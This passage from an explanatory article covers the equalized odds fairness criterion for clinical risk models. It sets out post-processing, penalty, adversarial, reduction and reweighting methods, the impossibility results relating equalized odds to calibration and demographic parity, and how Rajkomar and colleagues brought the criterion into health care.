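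Group A has the same number of misses and false alarms as under the yes/no correction, but they affect different patients. Under the yes/no correction, a patient with a score of 95 could lose an alert and a patient with a score of 2 could gain one. Using two thresholds prevents both, which makes the method easier to defend clinically, although the random draw still determines whether about 440 of the 1,000 patients in this example get an alert. Equal opportunity requires only one fixed threshold per group and no draws.

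### When is post-processing optimal?

Hardt and colleagues prove that post-processing is optimal if the score is each patient's true probability of the outcome, given the group and everything else in the data. In that case, some rule based only on the score and the group has the lowest expected loss of any rule that satisfies equalized odds, including rules trained to satisfy it.

Statisticians call such a score Bayes optimal, and real models only approximate it. For an imperfect score, Hardt and colleagues show that the extra loss is at most 2√2 times its distance from the ideal score. To measure the distance, they compare the shares of patients above each threshold under the two scores, separately for ill and well patients in each group, and take the largest difference. The bound is loose. At a distance of 0.05, it allows an extra loss of 0.14 per patient, on a scale where the worst error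 has a loss of 1. By comparison, the corrected alert in the worked example has a total loss of 0.08 per patient, and flagging nobody would have a loss of 0.15.

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how badly post-processing can do when the condition fails. Half of all people have the outcome, and the data contain only each person's group and one other feature. Group membership matches the outcome for 95% of people, and the other feature matches it for 90%. A yes/no model trained only to minimize errors will use the group and ignore the feature, so it flags everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Its predictions therefore contain no information beyond group membership. The only post-processed rules that satisfy equalized odds ignore the group as well, and they are wrong half the time. A model that used the feature alone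 would have satisfied the criterion with an error rate of 10%.

A full probability score would have avoided this failure because it would have kept the information in the second feature. But Woodworth and colleagues show that a score can fail in the same way if the developer restricts the model, for instance to a small number of inputs. This restriction is realistic, since many bedside scores use only a few variables. The size of the loss is less realistic, because race or sex rarely predicts a clinical outcome nearly that well. The example shows that this failure can happen, but it doesn't indicate how much accuracy a typical hospital would lose.

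Tang and Zhang find more generally that, for yes/no outputs, training a model under equalized odds with all the features available can do at least as well as correcting the output of a model trained without that constraint. They present this as complementing the proof by Hardt and colleagues, which concerns an ideal score.

Woodworth and colleagues recommend training a model on half of the data while requiring the groups' error rates to be approximately equal, then using the other half for post-processing. The first step keeps useful features in the model. The second removes any gap in error rates that training may leave in new patients. This gap can be larger when the developer chooses from a more complex family of models. If it is three percentage points, removing it adds at most three points to the overall error rate.

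### Training with a penalty

The simplest way to build the criterion into training is to add a penalty for violating it. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained clinical models to minimize

average prediction loss + λ × R

where R measures the violation and λ sets how much weight it gets. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. For equalized odds,

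R = sum, over outcomes y and groups g, of D(scores in group g with outcome y, scores of all patients with outcome y).

D is a distance between two distributions. The penalty compares the scores of ill patients in each group with the scores of all ill patients, and does the same for well patients. If every distance is zero, the score meets the strong version of the criterion.

Pfohl and colleagues used two forms of D. The maximum mean discrepancy compares the whole distributions. The squared difference between their averages is simpler but can miss large differences. For example, two groups of ill patients can have the same average score while one has many more patients below the alert's threshold. In the team's tests on patient records, these penalties made models perform worse within groups on most measures.

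Researchers are still proposing new distances. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) tests one on the Adult dataset, United States census records that fairness researchers often use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With sex as the protected attribute, the new penalty left an equalized odds gap of 2.3 points at 83.3% accuracy, while post-processing left a gap of 2.1 points at 80.3% accuracy. The difference between the gaps is well within the variation across runs, so the two methods were about equally fair, and the penalty was three points more accurate. This comparison covers only one dataset and comes from the paper that introduces the penalty.

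### Adversarial training

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, replace the fixed distance with a second model, called the adversary. The developer trains the adversary to predict a person's group from the main model's prediction and the true outcome. If the adversary is more accurate with both than with the outcome alone, the main model's prediction contains additional information about the group, which violates equalized odds. The developer then adjusts the main model to make the adversary less accurate.

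Training proceeds in small steps. Let g be the gradient of the main model's prediction loss, and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the main model's weights. Ordinary training moves the weights against g. Zhang and colleagues move them against

g − (the part of g that lies along h) − αh.

Subtracting the part along h prevents a step that improves prediction from also helping the adversary. The last term makes the adversary worse, and α controls how strongly.

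They tested the method on the Adult data, with these results:

| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences between women and men were not statistically significant. As in the worked example, much of the equality came from additional errors. The model missed more high-earning men than before and about as many high-earning women.

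The proof that the method works assumes that training converges and that the adversary's loss has a convenient mathematical shape, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge it lacks for most neural networks. Their first attempts often ended closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Increasing α gradually during training helped, but they still describe adversarial training as "hard to get right and often touchy".

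A related approach uses the adversary to clean the data before anyone builds a classifier. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves that the score of the best possible adversary sets an upper limit on the equalized odds gap of any yes/no classifier built on the cleaned data. An adversary trained in practice may score lower than the best possible one, so its low score does not guarantee a small gap.

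### Reductions and reweighting

Penalties and adversaries both change how a model learns, so the developer needs access to the training algorithm. The method in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) needs only an ordinary algorithm that accepts a different weight for each training example. It is called a reduction because it turns the fairness problem into a series of ordinary training problems.

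The developer first sets a tolerance, such as two percentage points, for how far each group's true and false positive rates may be from the overall rates. The algorithm then trains a model, finds the limits that the model breaks, raises the cost of breaking them, and trains again. For a patient in group a with outcome y, the cost of a flag changes by

λ(a, y) ÷ P(a, y) − [sum of λ(g, y) over all groups g] ÷ P(y).

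P(a, y) is the share of training patients who are in group a and have outcome y, and P(y) is the share of all training patients who have outcome y. λ(a, y) is a penalty for flagging patients in group a with outcome y. It goes up when the model flags them too often and down when it flags them too rarely. For example, if the model raises too many false alarms in group B, the penalty for flagging a well patient from that group is higher in the next round, and the next model flags fewer of them.

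The result is a collection of models, each with a probability. The software uses these probabilities to pick a model at random for each prediction, so chance affects a patient's prediction only when the models give different answers. A hospital that wants no randomness can use a version called grid search, which tries many combinations of penalties and keeps the single model with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. This is practical for two groups, where the search has two dimensions, but with four groups it has six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation.

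*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standardized information sheets on bias mitigation methods, notes that in the AIF360 version of grid search, the difference between two groups can be up to twice the tolerance the user enters. A hospital that enters 0.05 may therefore get true positive rates that are 10 percentage points apart.

Reweighting is simpler and leaves the algorithm unchanged. The developer gives some patients more weight in the training data so that the outcome appears equally common in every group. In the widely used formula of Kamiran and Calders, the weight for group a and outcome y is

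(number in group a × number with outcome y) ÷ (number in group a with outcome y × total number).

If 100 of 1,000 patients in group A are ill and 200 of 1,000 in group B are ill, each ill patient gets a weight of 1.5 in group A and 0.75 in group B. Once the well patients are weighted in the same way, the weighted base rate is 15% in both groups. Yu and colleagues go further and weight the data so that half of each group appears to have the outcome.

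Yu and colleagues argue that equalized odds requires equal weighted base rates across groups if the developer changes nothing else about training. Their proof assumes that the model's average prediction in each group matches that group's weighted base rate. Equal weighted base rates are not sufficient, because the weights they propose guarantee only that the average score of ill patients plus the average score of well patients is the same in every group. True positive rates can still differ. The weights also distort the predicted probabilities. A model trained on data weighted so that half the patients appear ill will greatly overestimate risk in a hospital where 15% are ill, unless the developer recalibrates it.

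### How the methods compare

Post-processing removes gaps more reliably than the alternatives but often reduces accuracy more. Agarwal and colleagues compared it with their reduction method on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Post-processing left gaps that were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its error rate was sometimes higher than that of the reduction method at similarly small gaps. Tang and Zhang also found that post-processing came closest to equalized odds among the methods they tested, though it did not have the lowest error. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data generated to protect people's privacy, again found post-processing the most reliable stage for intervention.

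These comparisons assume competent use, and Narla's evaluation shows that ThresholdOptimizer can increase the equalized odds difference instead of reducing it. One of the eight tests used a survey of 15,830 people's medical care, with race as the protected attribute. The difference rose from 0.053 to 0.071 for a random forest, though it fell from 0.056 to 0.039 for a second type of model and from 0.034 to 0.030 for a third.

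The likely cause is that Narla chose the thresholds on the same records used to train the models. A random forest almost memorizes its training data, so its scores look far more accurate on those records than they will be for new people. In a separate check on demographic parity, choosing the thresholds on held-out records turned a similar failure into an improvement. A hospital should therefore fit any correction on patients whose records were not used to train the model.

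Small groups were also a problem because they could raise the measured equalized odds difference. One model on the COMPAS data had a difference of 1.000 before correction, but 0.296 when groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data were excluded. The correction also sometimes widened the gap between groups whose rates were already close. In a model of loans to farm businesses, the difference rose from 0.073 to 0.177.

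### What if the group is unknown or wrong?

Every method described so far needs each patient's group while the developer is building or correcting the model. Post-processing as Hardt and colleagues designed it also needs the group for each new patient, because the group determines which thresholds or probabilities apply. Penalties, adversaries, reductions and reweighting need it for new patients only if the developer includes it among the model's inputs. Not needing the group is an advantage in an emergency department, where the first score may appear before staff have recorded a patient's race or ethnicity.

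Newer forms of post-processing relax this requirement. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) includes a framework that covers equalized odds both with and without the group at prediction time. *CAFP* (2026) averages a model's predictions across the possible values of the protected attribute, so that the recorded value no longer affects the result. The paper proves an upper limit on the equalized odds gap but does not guarantee equality. It also concludes that the method cannot create new violations, which seems too strong. If a model satisfies equalized odds because it adjusts for the group, averaging removes the adjustment and the gap can return.

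Group records can also be wrong. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) considers a hospital that fits the correction on faulty records but knows each new patient's true group. It proves that the correction will not widen either gap if two conditions hold. First, among patients with the same outcome and true group, errors in the records must be unrelated to the model's prediction. Second, for ill and well patients separately, the two groups' record error rates must add up to at most 100%, and neither rate can be 100%.

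The second condition is easy to meet, but the first is harder to check. It could fail if, for example, clerks more often guess the race of patients who arrive unconscious, since those patients also tend to have high risk scores. Awasthi and colleagues show that even a moderate failure of this condition can leave the groups' error rates further apart than before.

In the worked example, suppose 20% of the records in each group list the wrong group, and these errors are unrelated to illness and to the alert. Mixing the groups makes them look more alike, so the recorded gap in true positive rates is under 6 percentage points when the real gap is 10. The hospital therefore corrects too little. If it knows each new patient's true group, gaps of about 4 points remain in both error rates.

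If the hospital uses equally faulty records for new patients, the remaining gaps are about 6 points, because some patients in each group also receive the other group's correction. An audit based on the same records would show no gap. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) addresses a version of this problem in which group labels are deliberately scrambled to protect privacy. Its method first trains a model that does not use the labels, then estimates the true error rates from the known rate of scrambling and solves a modified linear program. A hospital could adapt this method only if it knew how often its records were wrong, which it could learn, for instance, by asking a sample of patients to check them.

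## Why does it conflict with calibration and other fairness criteria?

In the 1,000-patient example, the alert flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of well patients in both groups. Because the base rate is 10% in group A and 20% in group B, 47% of flags are correct in group A and 67% in group B. Better training data would not remove this difference, because the predictive values must differ whenever the error rates are equal, the base rates differ and the alert raises some false alarms.

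### Equal error rates, unequal predictive values

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a response to the COMPAS dispute, gives the formula behind this. Let p be a group's base rate, and let TPR, FPR and PPV stand for the true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value. True positives make up a share TPR × p of the whole group, and false positives make up a share FPR × (1 − p). Among flagged patients, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Therefore

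[FPR × (1 − p)] ÷ [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV,

which rearranges to

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR.

This gives 1/9 × 90/80 × 80% = 10% for group A and 1/4 × 80/160 × 80% = 10% for group B.

The odds of illness are 2.25 times as high in group B as in group A. If both error rates are the same in the two groups, a flagged patient is therefore more likely to be ill in group B. If the hospital requires equal predictive values, the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate must be 2.25 times as high in group B. For example, if 80% of ill patients are flagged in each group, 67% of flagged patients will be ill in both groups only if the false positive rate is 4.4% in group A and 10% in group B.

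As with a positive diagnostic test, a flag from this alert multiplies a patient's odds of illness by TPR ÷ FPR, which is 8 in both groups. The odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9 in group A and from 1:4 to 2:1 in group B. Equalized odds makes the multiplier the same, but the odds after a flag still differ because the groups start from different odds.

The conflict disappears when the two groups have equal base rates. When base rates differ, a useful alert can still satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity if it raises no false alarms, even if it misses patients, as Smola and Smola (2026) show in *The Pokémon Theorem*. This exception is usually stated more strictly than necessary, as requiring a perfect classifier, for instance in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An alert that flagged 60% of the ill and none of the well would have a predictive value of 100% in both groups,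 but 4% of unflagged patients in group A would be ill, compared with 9% in group B. With different base rates, only a perfect alert makes both a flag and the absence of one equally informative in the two groups.

### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores. They consider three conditions:

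- Calibration within groups: among patients of either group with a score of v, a share v are ill.
- Balance for the negative class: well patients have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: ill patients have the same average score in both groups.

A score can be calibrated and meet both balance conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. This theorem applies however the scores are produced, including by human judgment. The same limit applies to the strong version of equalized odds, which is stricter than balance because it requires the whole distribution of scores to match, not just the average.

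The proof needs only two linear equations. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of ill patients in it. (Ten patients with a score of 30% contribute 3 to the total, and on average three of them are ill.) Let x be the average score of well patients and y the average score of ill patients. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Group A has 900 well and 100 ill patients, and group B has 800 and 200, so

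900x + 100y = 100

800x + 200y = 200.

Dividing the first equation by 100 and the second by 200 gives 9x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 5x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every well patient must have a score of 0 and every ill patient a score of 100%, which is perfect prediction.

If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and many values of x and y would solve them. The three conditions would then be compatible, but a particular score might still not meet them. A score that gives every patient the shared base rate always meets them, but it is useless for deciding whom to treat. Perfect prediction requires records that determine each patient's outcome in advance, and few clinical outcomes can be determined this way.

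*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) extends the conflict to any number of groups and outcomes, as in a triage model with five levels of urgency. The main requirement is that at least one of the model's predictions is ambiguous, meaning that some patients with each true outcome receive it.

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a different reason, which has nothing to do with what a flag means. With equal error rates, the formula given earlier for a group's flagged share makes the gap between the groups

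(TPR − FPR) × (difference in base rates).

The gap is 7 points for the example alert. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the alert is as likely to flag a well patient as an ill one, so it gives no information about who is ill. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also finds that a model with equalized odds must meet an extra condition to satisfy demographic parity.

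Calibration also conflicts with demographic parity if the latter requires scores to have the same distribution in both groups. A calibrated score averages 10% in group A and 20% in group B, so the distributions cannot match. When base rates differ, no imperfect but informative score can therefore satisfy more than one of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration.

Approximate versions of the criteria are easier to combine. Smola and Smola prove that the gap in flagged shares plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps must be at least the base-rate gap times (TPR − FPR). If a hospital flagged equal shares of groups A and B, using an alert with the same TPR − FPR as the one in the example, at least one error rate would differ between the groups by 7 percentage points or more. If the base rates were 10% and 12%, the minimum would be 1.4 percentage points.

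How close a model gets to either criterion also depends on the data. In the medical care survey that Narla used, a correction for demographic parity cut the gap in flagged shares by 81% for one model, while a correction for equalized odds cut the equalized odds difference by only 12%. On student data, the corresponding reductions for another model were 9% and 64%.

### Why a calibrated score gives unequal error rates

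Suppose every patient's true risk is either 5% or 30%, and the score equals that risk. The higher risk applies to 20% of group A and 60% of group B, which again gives base rates of 10% and 20%. The hospital flags everyone with a risk of at least 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 30% risk (flagged) | 200 | 600 |
| Patients at 5% risk (not flagged) | 800 | 400 |
| Ill patients | 100 | 200 |
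| Ill and flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Well and flagged | 140 | 420 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 15.6% | 52.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |

The score is exactly right, and the hospital treats patients with the same risk alike in both groups. Even so, equalized odds fails, because one error rate differs between the groups by 30 percentage points and the other by 37. Of the patients who stayed well, more than half in group B had a 30% risk, whereas most in group A were never at high risk. The error rates depend on this difference in the mix of patients as well as on the quality of the score.

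Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this effect infra-marginality in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. A threshold determines what happens to patients at the margin, those with a risk close to 20%. An error rate is an average over all ill or all well patients, including those far from the margin, so it can differ between groups even when the hospital applies the same standard to both.

The direction of the gaps in the table is also typical. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes a simulation with 20,000 people in two groups of equal size, a calibrated score, and base rates of 50% and 30%. At every shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate had more false positives and fewer false negatives.

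Groups with equal base rates can still have different error rates, because error rates also depend on how risk is spread within each group. If every patient in a group C has a 10% risk, the group's base rate is the same as group A's. But at a threshold of 20%, the alert flags nobody in group C, so the true positive rate there is 0%, compared with 60% in group A.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, conclude that a clinical model trained in the ordinary way, on enough representative data and with inputs that reveal the group, should be close to calibrated in each group. It will then usually have unequal error rates if the groups differ in how common the outcome is or how risk is distributed.

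*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines six ways in which groups' data can differ and which properties the best possible predictor would have in each. Equalized odds was guaranteed only under label shift, and only if the model did not use the patient's group. Under label shift, ill patients have the same mix of symptoms and test results in every group, as do well patients, and only the frequency of illness differs. A model that uses only symptoms and test results then has equal error rates across groups but is miscalibrated, because patients with the same findings are at higher risk in the group where the disease is more common. Adding the patient's group to the model restores calibration but makes the error rates unequal.

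In the example with risks of 5% and 30%, a hospital can equalize the error rates only by treating similar patients differently. Unless it flags everyone or nobody, any rule based on this score that satisfies equalized odds must flag some patients at 5% risk in group A and leave out some at 30% risk in group B. One such rule flags all 200 higher-risk patients and a random 255 of the others in group A, but only a random 485 of the 600 higher-risk patients in group B. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 73% and a false positive rate of 42%. Corbett-Davies and Goel object to such adjustments because they can harm members of both groups.

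### Keeping calibration and one error rate

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked how much of equalized odds could survive if the score had to stay calibrated. They measure errors from the score itself, before any threshold. The generalized false positive rate is the average score of well patients. The generalized false negative rate is the average amount by which ill patients' scores fall short of 100%. For a calibrated score, the base rate ties the two together:

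generalized false negative rate = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × generalized false positive rate.

The multiplier is 9 in group A and 4 in group B, so the groups can share one of these rates but not both, unless both rates are zero.

To equalize one rate, the developer has to make the score worse for the group with the lower rate. Pleiss and colleagues do this by withholding information. A randomly chosen share α of that group's patients receive the group's base rate as their score, whatever is in their charts, and the score stays calibrated. If the generalized false negative rate is 50% in group A and 40% in group B, and giving everyone in group B the base rate would raise its rate to 80%, then

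α = (50 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 25%.

A quarter of group B's patients lose their individual scores, and no one in group A gets a better score. Equalizing one error rate also widens the gap in the other, because group B's generalized false positive rate rises from 10% to 12.5% while group A's stays at 5.6%. Pleiss and colleagues prove that, if neither group's original score can be improved, no calibrated alternative achieves this equality with fewer errors.

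When a score is weak, equalizing an error rate can require withholding all the information the score provides about one group's patients. In the example with risks of 5% and 30%, the generalized false negative rate is 80% in group A and 72.5% in group B. Equalizing these rates requires α = 100%, so that every patient in group B gets a score of 20%. The generalized false positive rates, which are 9% and 18%, cannot be equalized, because withholding information can raise group A's rate only to 10%.

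Pleiss and colleagues found that the difficulty of combining calibration with equal error rates varied across real datasets. They predicted heart conditions in middle-aged and older people from records of 906 adults, counting a false negative as three times as bad as a false positive. This weighted sum of errors was already about the same in the two age groups, so equalizing it took little change. But one group could still have more false negatives and the other more false positives. In predictions of income, equalizing false negatives between women and men widened the gap in false positives. For COMPAS, no calibrated adjustment could equalize the false positive rates. The researchers advise that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened form of both.

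### Calibrated scores with equalized decisions

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies calibration and equal error rates to the same output. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) instead requires the score to be calibrated and error rates to be equal only in the yes/no decisions made by applying a shared threshold to that score.

In the earlier example, the hospital can do this by giving the 200 higher-risk patients and the 255 randomly chosen lower-risk patients in group A their average risk, 16%, as a common score, and leaving the rest at 5%. In group B, 485 of the higher-risk patients keep their score of 30%, and the other 115 share a score of 10.6% with the 400 lower-risk patients. Every score is now calibrated, and a threshold of 15% gives both groups a true positive rate of 73% and a false positive rate of 42%.

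This method discards information, since some patients whom the hospital knew to be at 30% risk now have scores of 16% or 10.6%. The predictive values are also unequal, at 16% in group A and 30% in group B, as Chouldechova's identity requires. The method works here only because the threshold has moved. At the original threshold of 20%, no such score exists, because equalized odds limits the average risk of flagged patients in group A to 16%.

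Calibration alone is a weak guarantee of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that bases its risk estimates only on an applicant's neighborhood and ignores income and credit history. The bank's scores could be calibrated for every group, and it could still deny loans to creditworthy people from minority groups who live in high-risk areas.

Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity either, as Chouldechova points out. Flags were equally reliable in the table above only because all flagged patients had the same risk. If flagged patients mostly had risks near 25% in one group and near 60% in the other, the predictive values would be very different even with a calibrated score. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes a way to choose decisions so that predictive values are equal between groups, for both flagged and unflagged patients. If the scores are off by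 at most 3 percentage points, each predictive value differs between groups by at most 6 points.

### How large is the conflict in practice?

Few hospitals would insist on exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem: if a score nearly meets all three conditions, then it must be nearly perfect or the base rates must be nearly equal. Smola and Smola put a size on the conflict. For a calibrated score, their result can be written as

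p_B × (gap among the ill) + (1 − p_B) × (gap among the well) = (base-rate gap) × (sum of group A's two generalized error rates).

Here p_B is group B's base rate, and each gap is group B's average score minus group A's. In the example with risks of 5% and 30%, the right side is 10 points × 0.89 = 8.9 points. The conflict shrinks as the base rates move closer together or the score becomes more accurate. If the base rates differed by one point and group A's error rates stayed the same, the weighted gap would be 0.9 points. Error rates at a threshold can differ by much more than these average scores, as they do in the example.

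In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue that the conflict matters less in practice than the theorems suggest. They counted the arithmetically possible combinations of false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values for two groups, using whole percentage points. Across all the base rates they tried, they found 3,640 combinations when these measures had to match exactly between groups and 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

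A tolerance in percentage points is lenient when false positives are rare. Suppose an alert catches 80% of the ill in both groups and has a false positive rate of 4% in group A and 9% in group B. Its predictive value is 69% in both groups, so it passes all three comparisons at a tolerance of 5 points. Yet a well patient in group B is 2.25 times as likely to get a false alarm. This is exactly the ratio that Chouldechova's identity requires, and the tolerance permits the disparity without reducing it.

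The criteria can be combined in fewer ways when the outcome is rare, even if the gap between the groups' base rates is the same. Bell and colleagues found more possible combinations at base rates of 40% and 50% than at 10% and 20%. They also searched five real datasets for selections of people that met the criteria together, capping the share of correct flags at 70%. In an employment dataset with base rates of 44% for women and 49% for men, they found such a selection for every number of people selected. They found none for an exam in Ukraine with base rates of 4% and 11%. Among 520 patients screened for diabetes in Bangladesh, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the outcome, and the criteria could be combined only when selecting 5% to 10% of the patients.

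These searches used the true outcomes to pick the people, so they show only that a suitable selection exists, not that a model could find it from information available beforehand. Bell and colleagues also point out that combining attributes makes the problem harder, because the largest difference in base rates among groups defined by both race and sex is at least as large as the difference between groups defined by race alone.

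*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops a different assumption, that people behave the same way whatever rule is used. If people respond to the incentives a rule creates, base rates can change, and a designer may be able to find a rule that equalizes both error rates and predictive values. This seems more relevant to lending or policing than to a deterioration alert, since patients don't choose whether they will need intensive care in the next six hours.

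For a particular model and population, a hospital can use a procedure in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* to check whether its limits on the gaps between groups can all be met together. If they can't, the procedure finds the smallest factor by which all the limits must be loosened. A hospital that cares more about missed patients than about false alarms may not want to loosen every limit by the same factor, and the paper leaves that choice to the people using the model.

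## How did it enter health care, and does any rule require it?

Rajkomar and colleagues brought equalized odds into the medical debate on health equity in December 2018, with an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Four of the five authors worked at Google, and the fifth, Marshall Chin, at the University of Chicago. The acknowledgments include Moritz Hardt, who helped name the criterion in 2016 and is a different person from the second author, Michaela Hardt. Earlier in 2018, the American Medical Association had called for health-care AI that addresses bias and avoids making disparities worse. Rajkomar and colleagues thought this too modest and wanted hospitals to use predictive models to narrow existing gaps in health.

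### Three aims

In one account, a fair model could equalize patients' outcomes, the model's performance, or the allocation of resources. Equalized odds is one form of equal performance.

They consider equal outcomes the most important aim. In its weaker form, the protected group and other patients benefit about equally from the model. In its stronger form, both benefit and any gap in their outcomes shrinks. Suppose 14% of deteriorating patients die in the protected group and 10% in the rest of the hospital. An alert that lowers both figures by two percentage points meets the weaker form, while one that lowers them to 9% and 8% meets the stronger.

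A hospital cannot observe these effects until the model is in use, and they are hard to predict, but it can check performance and allocation beforehand. In the article, equalized odds is therefore a limited but practical early check on a model that might later lead to unequal outcomes.

The three common versions of equal performance are equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Equal allocation is demographic parity, though Rajkomar and colleagues would let a hospital first adjust for relevant differences between groups, such as patients' other illnesses.

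### The two cases

Their first case is the intensive-care alert described earlier, which might miss more African American patients because its training data contain too few of them. Rajkomar and colleagues use the term automation bias for clinical teams' misplaced trust in such an alert. They also warn of dismissal bias, in which staff may learn to discount alerts for these patients, even correct ones, if the alert's positive predictive value is lower for them.

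In the second case, a hospital has few case managers and wants them to prevent delays in discharge. It builds a model to predict which inpatients could go home earliest and sends the case managers to those patients. But living in a poor or mostly African American ZIP code predicts a longer stay, so the model directs help toward patients from richer, mostly white neighborhoods.

This case comes from University of Chicago Medicine, where data scientists and the hospital's Diversity and Equity Committee identified the problem and wrote a local checklist for building and deploying models. The article gives no figures for the case.

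Equalized odds would not have revealed the problem. Suppose that 40% of patients from richer neighborhoods and 20% from poorer ones can go home early, and that in both groups the model flags 80% of those who can and 10% of those who cannot. The error rates are equal, yet 38% of the richer group and 24% of the poorer one would get case managers. Equalized odds allows flag rates to differ when the difference comes from base rates. That is reasonable when the flagged patients are those who are ill, but much less so when they are those likely to leave soon anyway.

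### Which errors matter most

Rajkomar and colleagues choose among the versions of equal performance by asking which error does the harm.

| Main harm | What to equalize |
|---|---|
| The model misses patients who need help | Sensitivity |
| False alarms lead to harmful procedures, such as unnecessary biopsies | Specificity |
| Clinicians learn to ignore flags for one group | Positive predictive value |

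They give a reason for each half of equalized odds but no case in which a hospital should prefer the whole criterion. Equalized odds seems to suit a cancer screening tool, where a missed tumor delays treatment and a false alarm can lead to a biopsy.

The intensive-care alert is harder, because low sensitivity and low predictive value could both harm the protected group. An alert can have equal sensitivity and equal predictive value across groups if its false positive rates are allowed to differ. A hospital that also wants equal specificity faces the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity. Rajkomar and colleagues describe that conflict as absolute, without mentioning that it arises only when base rates are unequal and prediction is imperfect. They also expect hospitals to reach satisfactory levels of whichever kinds of fairness the hospitals want, but offer no evidence.

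### What a correction can do

The article also describes a risk in forcing a model to meet any of these criteria. A hospital can raise the alert's sensitivity for African American patients by lowering their threshold, but this produces more false alarms, and staff may start to ignore alerts for that group.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients in the protected group are ill. At the original threshold, the alert catches 60 of them and flags 72 well patients, so 45% of its flags are correct. At a lower threshold, it catches 80 and flags 180 well patients, so only 31% are correct. If the response team acts on every alert, it reaches 20 more ill patients than before. If the team starts skipping a quarter of the alerts at random, it reaches about 60 ill patients, and the gain is lost. Whether the lower threshold helps these patients therefore depends partly on how the team responds to the alerts.

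A hospital can satisfy equalized odds by making the model less accurate for the better-served group. Rajkomar and colleagues say this undermines beneficence, the duty in medical ethics to act for patients' good. In the earlier worked example, correcting the yes/no alert made it less accurate for group A.

Equalizing error rates may not lead to equal outcomes. The treatment that follows a flag may work less well in the protected group, for instance because researchers have not studied how its members respond to a drug. Outcomes can also be equal without equal error rates, because clinicians who know that an alert is weak for some patients may make up for it by watching those patients more closely.

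Rajkomar and colleagues base these arguments on plausible scenarios. They did not train a model, correct it and follow patients, and they do not claim to know what the result would be. In another example, where past disparities in cardiac catheterization have distorted the records, they say it is uncertain how a corrected model would affect disparities overall.

### From design to monitoring

One popular remedy, which they call unawareness, is to leave group membership out of the model. They deliberately do not recommend it, because a complex model can infer the group from other inputs, as Hardt and colleagues had also argued. For example, researchers had trained a model to identify patients' self-reported sex from photographs of the retina, which ophthalmologists cannot do. Removing inputs may also make predictions worse for everyone. They ask developers to make sure that patients in the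 protected group can be identified, because a hospital cannot measure the group's error rates otherwise, and to weigh this need against privacy.

Their recommendations cover the whole life of a model:

| Stage | What Rajkomar and colleagues ask for |
|---|---|
| Design | Review the goal with diverse stakeholders, including protected groups; decide which groups to protect; look for distorted labels and consider alternatives |
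| Data collection | Document the data; check that the protected group has enough patients and enough information about each |
| Training | Take the fairness goals into account |
| Evaluation | Measure performance and allocation in each group; try the predictions out with clinicians before they affect patients |
| Launch review | Decide with all stakeholders, including representatives of the protected group, whether to use the model |
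| Deployment | Launch gradually; monitor the measures with automated alerts; collect feedback; consider a formal trial |

The article discusses error rates mainly in relation to the training and evaluation stages. It recommends that developers measure departures from equal performance and "consider mitigating them" during training or by post-processing. It sets no tolerance for these departures and leaves the type of fairness and the acceptable level to clinical and ethical judgment.

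The trial they have in mind could use a stepped-wedge design, in which wards or hospitals start using a model at different times and those still waiting serve as a comparison. It could measure what happens to patients in each group, which error rates do not measure.

### How later guidance has used the article

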